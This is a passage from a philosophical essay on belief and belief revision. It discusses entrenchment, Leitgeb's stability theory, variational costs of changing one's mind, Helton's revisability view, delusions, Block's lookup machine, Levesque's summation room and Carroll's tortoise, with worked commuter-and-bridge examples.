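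Suppose she takes this bus every day and the bridge will reopen tomorrow. With invented numbers, the conditional might be worth 5 to her and the belief that the bridge is closed 2. She should then give up the belief about the bridge and lose 2 rather than 5. An engineer who needs to know whether he can start work on the bridge this morning might reasonably give up the conditional instead.

If the two losses are equal, Levi advises suspending judgement about both claims. This seems mistaken, because giving up both loses more information than giving up one. Levi replied with a "damped" measure of value, on which suspending judgement between equally good options counts as no worse than taking one of them. The measure may seem designed to give the answer he wanted, but the alternative is to choose arbitrarily. Choosing arbitrarily also has a surprising consequence, which logicians discovered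 early on. If someone always keeps as many sentences as possible when she gives up a belief, and then accepts its negation, she ends up with an opinion on every question her language can express.

Levi's measure is better suited to determining which beliefs a person should give up than which she will find hard to give up. A woman's belief that her late father never lied may contribute almost nothing to any inquiry she is conducting. Yet it may have a strong hold on her, in the sense used earlier, so that she resists all evidence against it. Levi's theory could represent this hold by assigning the belief a high value, but that value would no longer measure information.

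### Stability

We are often less than certain of what we believe. On a view often attributed to John Locke, a person believes a claim, or ought to believe it, if its probability for her is above some threshold short of certainty. Rott, in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, mentions two well-known faults of this view. It allows people to believe two claims without believing that both are true, and it can easily make their beliefs inconsistent. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. With a threshold of 0.9, a person would believe of every ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win.

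Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory adds the requirement that a believed claim be stable. A claim A is stable if its probability given B, written P(A | B), stays above the threshold for any information B that is compatible with A and has a probability above zero.

Suppose the bus is late, and that the cause must be a closed bridge, a breakdown or heavy traffic, but only one of them. The commuter and her colleague assign these probabilities:

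| | Bridge | Breakdown | Traffic | Bridge or breakdown | The same, on learning that the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54 |
| Colleague | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 0.45 |

Both of them give "the bridge or a breakdown" a probability of 0.70. Then they learn that the bridge is open, which is compatible with the claim because there might have been a breakdown. The commuter's probability for the claim falls to about 0.54 and her colleague's to about 0.45. No other compatible information would lower either probability further. With a threshold of one half, the claim is therefore stable for the commuter but not for her colleague.

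With a threshold of one half, a claim is stable if the least likely possibility it allows is more likely than all the possibilities it excludes put together. The commuter's claim passes this test because its least likely possibility has a probability of 0.35 and the excluded ones total 0.30. Her colleague's fails, since 0.25 is less than 0.30. A different claim is stable for him, that the cause is the bridge or traffic, because 0.30 is more than the 0.25 he gives to a breakdown.

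In Leitgeb's theory, the strongest claim a person believes must be stable, and she also believes whatever follows from it. Her beliefs are then consistent, and if she believes two claims, she also believes their conjunction. The lottery causes no contradiction, because the claim that ticket 7 will lose isn't stable. If she learned that the winner was either ticket 7 or ticket 8, the probability that ticket 7 will lose would fall to one half. The theory also helps with Doyle's question about entrenchment. Of any two of her stable claims, one implies the other, so they can serve as the layers of a ranking like Grove's. Her probabilities can therefore supply the ranking that AGM leaves open.

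Some of the results are hard to accept. Nobody is permitted to believe that a given ticket will lose, even in a lottery with a million tickets. Whether a claim is stable can also depend on how finely the thinker divides the possibilities. If the commuter starts to distinguish flat tyres from engine failures and gives each 0.175, "the bridge or a breakdown" is no longer stable for her. Its probability would fall to 0.175/0.475, or about 0.37, if she learned that the cause was either a flat tyre or traffic. She is then no longer permitted to believe the claim, although its probability is still 0.70 and she has learned nothing new about buses. Leitgeb accepts that what people should believe depends on which possibilities they distinguish in the context. That avoids inconsistency within any one context, but it makes belief oddly sensitive to vocabulary, since a mechanic who has names for more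 kinds of breakdown would have to believe less than the commuter.

Stability differs from stubbornness. The commuter will give up her stable claim at once if she learns that traffic was the cause, because the two are incompatible. Stability also differs from how much evidence someone has, which is what separated the two observers of the coin. The commuter and her colleague may have the same amount of evidence, but they spread their probability differently over the alternatives. Leitgeb defines stability as all or nothing, so *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) makes it a matter of degree in order to test language models.

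### The cost of moving

Changing one's mind may also take effort, or make life worse. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, propose a formula for this. They suppose that a thinker who makes an observation moves from her old probabilities, *p*, to whichever new probabilities, *q*, give the highest value of

belief utility − λ × KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

The second term is the penalty for changing beliefs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all possibilities, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. The number λ sets how much this distance matters. When λ is close to zero, the thinker can believe whatever suits her, and when it is very large, her beliefs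 barely change.

Belief utility has two parts. One is affective utility, or how good it is for the thinker to have the belief. The other is accuracy, or how well the belief explains what she has observed, multiplied by a number α for how much she cares about accuracy. When α and λ both equal one and she has no affective preference, Bayes's theorem gives the best new probabilities.

Say the commuter is 90% sure that the bridge is closed. She then sees a van coming from that direction, which is nine times as likely if the bridge is open. Bayes's theorem takes her to 50%. In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, affective utility rises in proportion to the probability of the state that the thinker would like to believe in. In that case the formula has a simple solution, which is easiest to write in odds. Let *u* be how much better it would be for her to be sure that the bridge is closed than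 to be sure that it is open. Then

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(*u*/λ).

Her old odds on the closure are 9 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1/9, which gives these results for different thinkers:

| Thinker | λ | α | *u* | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Finds change costly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wants the bridge to be closed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
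| Finds change costly but cares more about accuracy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

A woman who finds it hard to change her mind about anything and a woman who is hoping for an excuse to stay at home respond to the van in almost the same way, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. It is therefore hard to infer why someone resists evidence from the resistance alone.

The Bayesian row raises a doubt about what the distance measures. Hyland and Albarracin criticise the Bayesian approach for assuming that revising beliefs has no cost, yet in their formula the Bayesian thinker has a λ of one, not zero. If λ were close to zero and she had no preference, she would ignore what she already believed and adopt whatever best explained the van. So part of what the formula counts as a cost is just the weight a sensible person gives to her existing beliefs, and only a λ that is high relative to α looks like effort.

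The distance has other odd features as a measure of effort. It is about 0.51 from 90% to 50%, but only 0.37 from 50% back to 90%. This may be realistic, since it can be easier to become confident than to stop being confident. Going directly from 90% to 10% is a distance of about 1.76, but stopping at 50% on the way reduces the total to about 0.88. Hyland and Albarracin conclude that persuasion should proceed in small steps. But with enough small steps, the total can be as close to zero as you like, so the formula measures the effort of a particular route, not of giving up the belief as such. And for one of Levi's fully certain believers, the distance to any doubt is infinite, so the formula can't represent such a person changing their mind.

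Hyland and Albarracin also consider social penalties, such as those a politician faces for breaking with her party. In their model, these are part of the belief's utility, not the distance. They cite studies in which American partisans expected much more backlash from their own side for dissenting than they would have received. The average overestimate had a standardized effect size of about 0.87, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Fear of a penalty that nobody would impose can therefore keep a person loyal to a belief.

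So far, the only evidence for the model itself comes from simulations. In one, two simulated thinkers started from the same point and saw the same evidence but preferred opposite conclusions. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ or α was low and came together as either number rose, though not always on the Bayesian answer. In another, a thinker chose between evidence that supported its preferred belief but required a large change and evidence that opposed it but required a small change. It chose the supporting evidence when λ was low and the opposing evidence when λ was high. The formula can therefore produce behaviour like human polarisation and confirmation bias. Many other formulas could do the same, so these results are weak evidence that people's minds work this way. Hyland and Albarracin say that tests on people are still to come.

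### Structure, information and effort

Entrenchment and stability describe how a claim relates to its alternatives and to a person's other beliefs. Levi measures the information she would lose by giving the claim up, and the variational model measures the effort of changing her beliefs. These measures can give different results even for the same belief. If the commuter stops believing the bridge is closed, she may also have to change her mind about the bus, the queue for the ferry and when her colleague will arrive. For Quine, that would make the change more disruptive. But as long as she keeps the same views about what would happen if the bridge were open or closed, these further changes add nothing to the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is the same as it would be for someone who had never thought about the bus.

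Mathematics alone does not determine which measure is correct. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, argues that formal criteria are not enough to justify choosing one system of belief change over another, and that we also have to consider the theory of knowledge behind each. For premise 6, the choice depends on which consequence of giving up a belief is supposed to show commitment. A belief base with a ranking best fits "must rework", and Levi's measure best fits "loses".

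None of these measures could define belief, because each also applies to things that aren't beliefs. A lawyer could rank the claims he accepts for the sake of his case by how reluctantly he would drop them in court, and the ranking could meet all five conditions on entrenchment. He might give up the claim that his client is innocent last, without believing it. Databases are an even clearer example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the logic of belief revision partly to programmers' methods for updating databases, and in 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among database entries for this purpose. An engineer could give the traffic database such priorities, so that when two entries conflicted, it would keep the closure and delete the rule about the bus. The result would match the commuter's choice, but the ranking alone wouldn't establish that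 either the database or the commuter believes anything.

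## Whether a belief must be costly to revise

Even if measures of cost can't define belief, revising any belief might still have some cost, as premise 6 implies. A claim that someone could drop at no cost would then be only a supposition.

1. Giving up a belief always costs the believer something.
2. Giving up a supposition costs nothing.
3. Anyone who represents a claim as true either believes it or supposes it.
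4. So anyone who represents a claim as true and could drop it at no cost is supposing it and doesn't believe it.

The conclusion follows from lines 1 and 3. Line 2 adds another way to tell the two apart, because with line 3 it implies that a person believes any claim she represents as true and would find costly to give up.

Line 3 is false as it stands, because people also imagine, pretend and accept things. That problem goes away if "suppose" covers all of these, but line 2 then becomes harder to defend, because some pretences are very hard to give up.

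### Beliefs that cost next to nothing

Many beliefs can be dropped without reworking anything else. A woman believes that her friend is at the library this afternoon, but stops believing it when he texts that he went swimming instead. She had no plans to meet him, so she has nothing else to change. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, give the example of the belief that the Amazon is the world's longest river, which people readily drop when they see evidence that the Nile is longer.

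One could reply that changing any belief takes a little mental work. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, explain how this work can grow. Someone might store, for every pair of objects on a table, which one is to the left of the other. With ten objects, she stores 45 beliefs, and moving one book can make nine of them false. If she stores only each object's position and works out the rest when needed, she has to change only one belief. The amount of work therefore depends on how her memory is organised, not on how committed she is to the belief that the book is on the left. Someone who merely supposed that the book was there might have to do the same work. People also sometimes don't do the work, as when they forget their reasons for a conclusion and keep believing it after one of those reasons turns out to be false.

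A better reply is that even a belief that is easy to revise is hard to drop for no reason. Suppose that, before the text arrives, someone offers the woman a hundred pounds to stop believing that her friend is at the library. She could say that he is somewhere else, or imagine him in the pool, but she couldn't stop believing that he is at the library just to get the money. If she were only supposing that he was there, she could stop at once and take the money.

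Beliefs and suppositions do differ in this way, but the difference isn't one of cost. The woman can't drop her belief for money, even though it matters very little to her, yet she drops it easily when the text arrives. She can drop it only for a reason that bears on where her friend is, and the text gives her one. This limit applies only to giving up a belief for a reason, since by next week she may have forgotten where she thought he was.

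### Other things that are costly to give up

Intentions, habits and loyalties can also be costly to give up. A man who has sold his flat to move to Lisbon would lose a lot by abandoning his intention to go. Smokers struggle to quit, and a football supporter may find it unthinkable to change clubs. None of these states consists in representing a claim as true, so a defender of the cost argument can set them aside.

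Assumptions that are hard to give up are more of a problem. Bratman's planner, who takes it for granted that building work will cost the top estimate, may have to redo her whole budget if she stops assuming it. Helton discusses a more troubling case from the novel *Uncle Vampire*. Its teenage protagonist, Carolyn, has an elaborate fantasy that her uncle is a vampire. She sincerely endorses it, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Eventually she tells a therapist that her uncle has been abusing her. Helton argues that Carolyn believes the truth about him and that this belief keeps the fantasy going. Since it would be very odd for a belief to sustain another belief that contradicts it, Helton takes the fantasy to be a pretence. One could object that Carolyn has two conflicting beliefs in different fragments of her mind. But if Helton is right, a pretence can be far harder to give up than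 a belief about a river.

The cost of giving up a belief is also easily confused with the cost of admitting that one has given it up. A minister who has lost his faith may keep preaching because he would otherwise lose his job, his house and most of his friends. Publicly renouncing the creed would cost him as much now as when he believed it.

### Helton's revisability view

If cost doesn't distinguish beliefs from other states, perhaps their relation to evidence does. On a common view, people are at least strongly inclined to revise their beliefs when evidence conflicts with those beliefs. Helton requires only that they be able to revise them. Her "argument from the norm of revision" has two premises.

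1. If someone believes a claim and has strong enough evidence against it, which nothing else she knows undermines, then rationality requires her to revise the belief, unless something more important overrides this.
2. If rationality requires someone to revise a mental state, she can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if someone believes a claim and has such evidence against it, she can revise the belief with those mechanisms and skills.

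Revising a belief here means weakening it, suspending it or dropping it. The first premise is plausible in ordinary cases, such as when a parent who believes her child didn't shoplift sees the security footage. Helton supports the second with the example of a person who can't read Mandarin. Rationality doesn't require her to correct a belief about what a text means by looking at its Mandarin translation, even if she could take lessons. Similarly, someone working through a long proof at the limit of her ability isn't irrational for missing a conclusion she can't reach.

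The ability to revise a belief doesn't have to be voluntary, just as people can recognise a voice without deciding to. A person can also have the ability while a mental state blocks its use. A juror who dislikes a defendant may be unable to stop believing he is guilty while she dislikes him. Helton says she still ought to revise the belief, because dislike is a mental state, not a missing skill.

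The view conflicts most sharply with the cost argument in the case of Sheryl, who has good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to change her mind about this one thing. The market moves to Sundays, and she sees the flyers, hears about the change from friends and even comes across the market one Sunday. She still turns up with her bags every Friday. On the cost argument, this is as clear a case of belief as there could be. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't believe the market is on Fridays, and must instead be supposing, entertaining or pretending it.

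Sheryl's behaviour makes this hard to accept. Helton points out that pretences guide action too, and that people draw all sorts of conclusions from suppositions. Those conclusions usually remain suppositions, but whether Sheryl believes what she infers from her view about Fridays seems to depend on whether she believes the view itself. This is a fair point about inference. But before the market moves, Sheryl need not differ from her neighbours in anything she says, does or thinks. It is strange, then, that on Helton's view they believe the market is on Fridays and she stopped believing it when the lesion formed.

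The second premise is also open to doubt. Helton answers the objection that norms of rationality don't guide anyone by saying that "a norm is a measuring tape, not a whip". But a clock that can't keep time is still a bad clock, and Sheryl's belief may likewise be a bad belief that she can't improve. Helton can reply that we also use norms of rationality to decide whom to blame, and that it would be unfair to blame Sheryl.

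Her argument also risks proving too much. If people should form beliefs only on good evidence, and "should" implies "can", then anyone who automatically believed whatever came to mind would have no beliefs. Mandelbaum thinks we are all like that at first. Helton concludes that there is no genuine norm about forming beliefs, because a theory shouldn't imply that people have few beliefs or none. Someone who is sure that Sheryl has a belief could reject the norm of revision in the same way. But it is harder to justify rejecting a norm to save one unusual case than to save nearly all our beliefs.

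### Ganapini's criticism

In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini objects to accounts that demand too much of beliefs and to accounts that demand too little. If beliefs must mostly respond to evidence, many stubborn convictions we normally call beliefs won't count. If sincerely asserting a claim is enough for believing it, too many states will count, because people are often wrong about their own attitudes.

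In a later paper, *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, Ganapini argues that Helton's appeal to ability doesn't solve the problem. One of her examples is Bob, who is so depressed that he can't see how loved he is. Until the depression lifts and he sees it again, he seems to believe that nobody loves him, although the depression has damaged the skills he would need to revise this belief. Helton classes moods as mental states, so she could say that Bob still has the ability but his mood blocks it, as dislike does for the juror. Ganapini, however, stipulates that the illness erodes the skills themselves. Which description is right is partly a medical question, and it seems odd that whether Bob has a belief should depend on the answer.

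Her other objection is that imaginings can pass Helton's test too. A child who pretends that a banana is a phone can stop when the game ends and agree that it is a banana. Helton offers revisability only as a necessary condition, so this doesn't refute Helton's view, but it means the condition can't distinguish belief from make-believe.

Ganapini's own test for belief is how people react when they notice that their attitudes conflict. If the attitudes are beliefs, people feel uncomfortable and try to restore coherence, though not always sensibly. They may change their minds, avoid the evidence or invent an explanation. A film director working on two films can imagine a different world on each set without this discomfort. Ganapini applies the test to a man who claims to believe that failing to make eye contact during a toast brings seven years of bad sex. He knows the idea is false and isn't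 bothered by the conflict, so she says he doesn't believe it.

The test works well there, but people sometimes live comfortably with a conflict between beliefs. A historian may believe every statement in her new book and also believe, from experience, that the book contains a mistake. She knows these beliefs can't all be true, and she says so in the preface without being troubled by it.

### Delusions and the beliefs behind them

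People with Capgras syndrome think that an impostor has replaced someone they love, and people with Cotard's syndrome think that they are dead. These ideas are notoriously hard to give up. Yet Mandelbaum and Porot observe in *How the Cognitive Science of Belief Can Transform the Study of Mental Health* that the Capgras patient doesn't call the police and the Cotard patient still eats dinner.

On Helton's view, whether these patients believe what they say depends on whether they could revise it. Carolina Flores argues that many of them could, but that strange bodily experiences or strong motives get in the way. Ganapini looks at how patients respond to objections. When someone told a woman with Capgras that the supposed impostor looked just like her son, she replied that his eyes were a different colour, that he was less brawny, and that her real son wouldn't kiss her. Ganapini takes such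 efforts to explain away the evidence as a sign of belief. This seems right for that woman but needn't hold for every patient, and Ganapini says each case needs checking.

Mandelbaum and Porot suggest that a patient with a delusion may be protecting his belief that he is sane, rather than the delusion itself. A Cotard patient whose stomach rumbles could conclude that he is alive, but he would then have to agree with the people who have been calling him irrational. He concludes instead that the stomachs of the dead sometimes rumble. Mandelbaum and Porot don't report a test of this account on patients, but they propose that clinicians encourage patients to reflect on their values before discussing the evidence. If that made patients more open to the evidence than discussion alone did, it would support the account.

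### Evidence that people protect central beliefs

Mandelbaum and Porot think everyone has such defences, which they call the psychological immune system. People who learn they were wrong about the capital of Vermont simply change their minds, but they resist evidence that they aren't good, clever or sane.

To show this on a large scale, Porot and Mandelbaum cite a 2018 study by Michelitch and Utych, which compared partisanship at different points in the electoral cycle in 86 countries. Partisanship was highest just before elections, on average 6 percentage points above its level in quieter periods. Porot and Mandelbaum argue that partisanship should usually fall as voters learn more about both sides, unless they accept the information that suits them and reject the rest. They grant that other causes contribute. An obvious one is that campaigns remind people which side they are on. Partisanship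 is also a poor measure of belief, because attachment to a party is a loyalty, which is costly to give up but is not a belief.

Some psychologists claim that contrary evidence can even strengthen a central belief. The classic source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and two colleagues reported that members of a small group became more committed after the flood they expected didn't come. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly opened archives to argue that the group broke up and its leader recanted. Ganapini notes that later evidence is also mixed. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some corrections made people surer of political misperceptions, but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and found no correction that had this effect. People may well protect central beliefs more than peripheral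 ones, but there is only weak evidence that contradiction makes them surer.

### Religious conviction

A person who leaves a religion can lose her family and friends, so if a belief must be costly to revise, religious convictions should be among the clearest examples of belief. Neil Van Leeuwen denies that they are ordinary factual beliefs. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that factual beliefs respond to evidence and guide people in every setting, and that what he calls religious credence does neither.

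Someone might be certain during worship that the gods are watching her, but never think about it at work. Ganapini uses a similar case against Helton. If the worshipper drops the idea whenever she cares about what is true, she apparently can revise it. But we can't tell from this ability whether worship stops her from revising a belief or leads her to imagine something. Ganapini's own test would be to point out the conflict and see whether it troubles her.

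Neil Levy argues, in reply to Van Leeuwen, that religious beliefs are factual beliefs. A similar dispute concerns political claims that express a person's identity. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes "splitters", who think such claims are closer to make-believe, and "lumpers", who count them as beliefs. Each side may be right about some people. A man who leaves his church after reading about the history of its scriptures was treating its claims as answerable to evidence, though other members of the church may never have done so.

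### Resisting pressure and yielding to evidence

The example of the friend at the library suggests that a belief should yield to evidence about whether it is true and resist other kinds of pressure.

| State | Could its holder drop it for a reward? | Can evidence change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a friend is at the library | No | Yes |
| Mathematician's supposition that √2 is a fraction | Yes | No, she already knows it is false |
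| Sheryl's view about the market | No | No |
| Capgras delusion | No | In some patients, after a while |

The condition explains how a belief that is easy to revise can still be a belief, and why a mathematician who keeps a supposition she knows to be false doesn't believe it. It also distinguishes stubbornness from commitment. Premise 6 would be more accurate if it said that commitment shows in what can and can't make a thinker give up a claim, and that the difficulty of revising the claim measures how much it matters to her. The dog at the door meets the revised condition too, since it loses interest when the car turns out to be the neighbour's. The condition therefore concerns the hold a claim has on a thinker, not answerability. Under this condition, experiments on language models need to distinguish giving way to a user's insistence from responding to new information.

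Pressure and evidence are often hard to separate, however. If five colleagues insist that the bridge is open, they put pressure on the commuter, but their testimony is also evidence. People's beliefs also don't fully resist influences other than evidence. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study in which repetition raised people's ratings of the truth of "The Earth is a perfect square". The first part of the condition can therefore require only that beliefs mostly resist such influences.

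It is just as unclear how far a belief must yield to evidence. In Hyland and Albarracin's model, the commuter who finds change costly lowers her confidence when she sees the van, though by less than a Bayesian would. If her confidence had fallen only from 90% to 89%, it would be hard to say whether her belief had yielded. Helton doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, leaving that to whichever theory of updating turns out to be correct. The condition also doesn't settle whether Sheryl has a belief, because someone who is sure that she has one will reject its second part.

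Meeting the condition isn't enough for belief either. If the traffic database were wired to a sensor on the barrier, the row for the bridge would change when the barrier lifted, regardless of what anyone offered or insisted. The row would track evidence rather than pressure at least as well as the commuter does, but nothing in the database would connect the closure with the 14 bus or anything else.

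## The difference between storing a claim and deducing from it

A database row wired to the barrier responds reliably to one thing and does nothing else with it. The same is true of an alarm that rings when the barrier comes down and a parrot trained to squawk "Closed!" when it sees the barrier. A table of stored answers can do more than an alarm, and a store of sentences can hold more than a single row, but neither deduces anything, because deduction also requires rules of inference.

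### Parrots and alarms

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars asked what separates an observer's report from a reliable signal. A person who says "This is green" only when something green is in front of her is a reliable indicator, like a thermometer. Sellars thought her words express knowledge only if she also knows that they are a reliable sign of something green. He added that nobody can have the concept of green without many other concepts, including some idea of the conditions in which things look the colour they are.

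Brandom built on this with a question he likes to start from, which Wanderer quotes in *Parrots* (2008). How does a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" near red things differ from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances? Both respond differently to red things than to other things, but Brandom points out that even a lump of iron responds differently to different conditions, since it rusts in damp air and not in dry. He answers that the person can use "That's red" as both a premise and a conclusion, for instance when she infers it from the fact that the thing is scarlet. More training in spotting red things would not give the parrot this ability.

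Real parrots may do better than Brandom's imaginary one. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot named Alex to name colours, shapes and materials. When she showed him two objects and asked what was the same about them, he could often say which of these they shared. Whether Alex inferred anything is debatable, but he used his words for more than one purpose, which an alarm can't do.

### A table of stored answers

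Suppose a machine has a vast number of responses instead of one, and each response depends on the whole conversation so far. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes such a machine to refute a view inspired by Alan Turing. Turing had proposed testing whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. Block first improves the proposal so that it defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, whether or not a judge thinks of them. He then argues that a machine could have this capacity and still have "the intelligence of a toaster".

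The programmers of Block's imagined machine list every remark someone could type to open a conversation, and write one sensible reply to each. They then list every remark that could follow each reply, answer those too, and carry on until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. To keep the replies consistent, they answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The finished machine only looks up the conversation so far in its records and prints the next line.

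If somebody asks about the bridge, the machine might print "It's closed, dear." If he then asks about the 14, it might print "That'll be going the long way round." A programmer worked out the second answer from the first, perhaps years earlier, though the person asking would naturally think that Bertha had done it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's brilliant play isn't evidence that he is a brilliant player.

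Block rejects the objection that, by his reasoning, the intelligence of every machine would belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would show intelligence of its own. When his machine prints a clever pun, however, it prints one that somebody on the team thought of.

No conversation would reveal how the machine works. If the user types that the bridge has just reopened, the machine gives a suitable reply that the programmers wrote in advance. The difference appears only when somebody edits the machine. If an engineer changes "It's closed, dear" to "It's open, dear", the machine still sends the 14 the long way round. In the route-planning program, changing the entry for the bridge changes every conclusion that depends on it.

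This supports Block's claim that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block points out that the machine's ignorance of recent news doesn't show this, because an intelligent castaway would be just as ignorant.

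### The summation room

Block's machine is possible only "in principle". If the user had just a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns would require about 10^60 stored replies, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes the problem of size precise with a simpler task. A person who can't add sits in a room, where he is given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum. He has a book, Book A, with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. Each path ends with the right answer, so the book has (10^10)^20, or 10^200, entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. The more usual estimate is about 10^80, which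 makes the book even less feasible. Leaving out most of the answers wouldn't help, because a book with 10^20 entries would contain a randomly chosen list only about once in 10^180 attempts.

Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of digits, and instructions for using it. The person starts with the right-hand column and uses the table to keep a running total of its digits. He writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats this until no columns are left. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has really learned to add.

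1. Anyone who can give the right sum for every such list, without outside help, either looks up the whole list or works out the sum from parts of the numbers.
2. Looking up whole lists would take 10^200 entries, and nobody can have that many.
3. So anyone who succeeds works out the sum from parts.
4. To work out sums in this way is to add.
5. So anyone who succeeds can add.

The argument is strong as far as line 3. Line 4 depends on how much of the task the stored table covers. Another of Levesque's books, Book C, comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers in 10^20 entries, which he thought was about the limit of what anyone could build. A person who uses the device to work through the list of twenty numbers, keeping track of what to carry, is still adding, only with very large "digits". But if the task were just to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would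 give the answer in one step, and Levesque would not say that its user could add.

Levesque objects that Block's "sufficiently large" table may be impossibly large. That is true, but it doesn't refute Block, who wants to show that intelligence isn't the same as a capacity to reply sensibly. A machine that nobody could build may still be a counterexample to a definition. Levesque's argument is about what we can infer from the evidence when a real machine answers sensibly across an enormous range of questions, which is that it isn't finding the answers in a list of all the questions.

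A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^250 different prompts of fifty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, so a model that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up whole prompts. This count doesn't rule out that the model looks up smaller pieces, or relies on shortcuts that happen to work for most questions people ask.

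The argument also doesn't show that the person in the room understands arithmetic. Levesque accepts that a user of Book B may never have heard of addition and may not realise that the marks are numbers, since the book could use unfamiliar symbols. This person could total the apples in twenty warehouses without knowing that his answer had anything to do with quantity. He also couldn't explain why part of a column's total moves to the next column, because the book gives no reason for the step. Levesque directs the argument at Searle's Chinese Room, where the dispute is about understanding a language, which seems to require more than following a correct method.

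### Stored sentences and Carroll's tortoise

A store of sentences avoids the problem of size, because it doesn't need a separate entry for every question. Suppose one contains these three:

1. The bridge is closed.
2. If the bridge is closed, the 14 takes the diversion.
3. If the 14 takes the diversion, the 14 is late.

If a passenger asks whether the 14 is late, a system that only retrieves sentences finds no answer, though anyone who reads the three sentences can see it. Adding a fourth sentence about how to use the others does not solve the problem. If an engineer adds "If sentences 1 and 2 are true, the 14 takes the diversion," the system still cannot retrieve a sentence that states where the 14 is going.

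Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) illustrates the difference between storing a claim and deducing from it. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles has to ask him to accept (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles is still writing down premises of this kind when the narrator returns some months later.

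If using premises always required a further premise saying that one may use them, nobody would ever reach a conclusion. At some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and the readiness to do so can't be another premise. Gilbert Ryle used Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise in the 1940s to argue that knowing how to reason isn't a matter of knowing further truths. A student may understand the premises and the conclusion, and even memorise the statement that the conclusion follows from the premises, without being able to follow the argument.

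The difference between storing a claim and deducing from it also holds for computers, even though they store their rules in the same memory as everything else. A computer can store any number of rules, but a rule has an effect only if a process carries it out. If that process is another program, something has to run that program too, and the series ends with circuits that operate without a further program to run them.

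Deduction needs both sentences to reason from and the ability to reason from them. Mrs. T could still reason but had almost no sentences left to reason from, which is the reverse of the Tortoise's problem.

### Deducing within limits

Now give the store of three sentences two rules:

- From "A" and "If A, then B", derive "B".
- From "If A, then B" and "If B, then C", derive "If A, then C".

In each round, the reasoner applies both rules wherever they fit and adds the results to what it has.

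| Claim | When the reasoner has it |
|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | From the start |
| The 14 takes the diversion | After one round |
| If the bridge is closed, the 14 is late | After one round |
| The 14 is late | After two rounds |
| If the 14 is not late, the bridge is not closed | Never |

A reasoner with time for only one round can tell a passenger about the diversion but not about the delay. With a second round, it can also report the delay, but further rounds produce nothing new. Although the claim in the bottom row follows from the stored sentences, the reasoner can't derive it in any number of rounds, because neither rule lets it infer the contrapositive of a conditional.

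Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, proposes modeling an artificial agent as having some initial beliefs in an internal language and a process for deriving some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. In the version Konolige published as a book in 1986, the agent applies its rules wherever it can, so it misses a consequence only when it lacks the rules to derive it, as in the bottom row of the table.

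The model was one answer to the problem of logical omniscience. Formal theories of belief had mostly followed Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 described belief in terms of the possibilities that a person's beliefs leave open. This approach implies that a person believes every logical consequence of their beliefs.

1. A person believes a claim if and only if it is true in every possibility that her beliefs leave open.
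2. If her beliefs together imply a claim, it is true in all of those possibilities.
3. So she believes everything that her beliefs imply.

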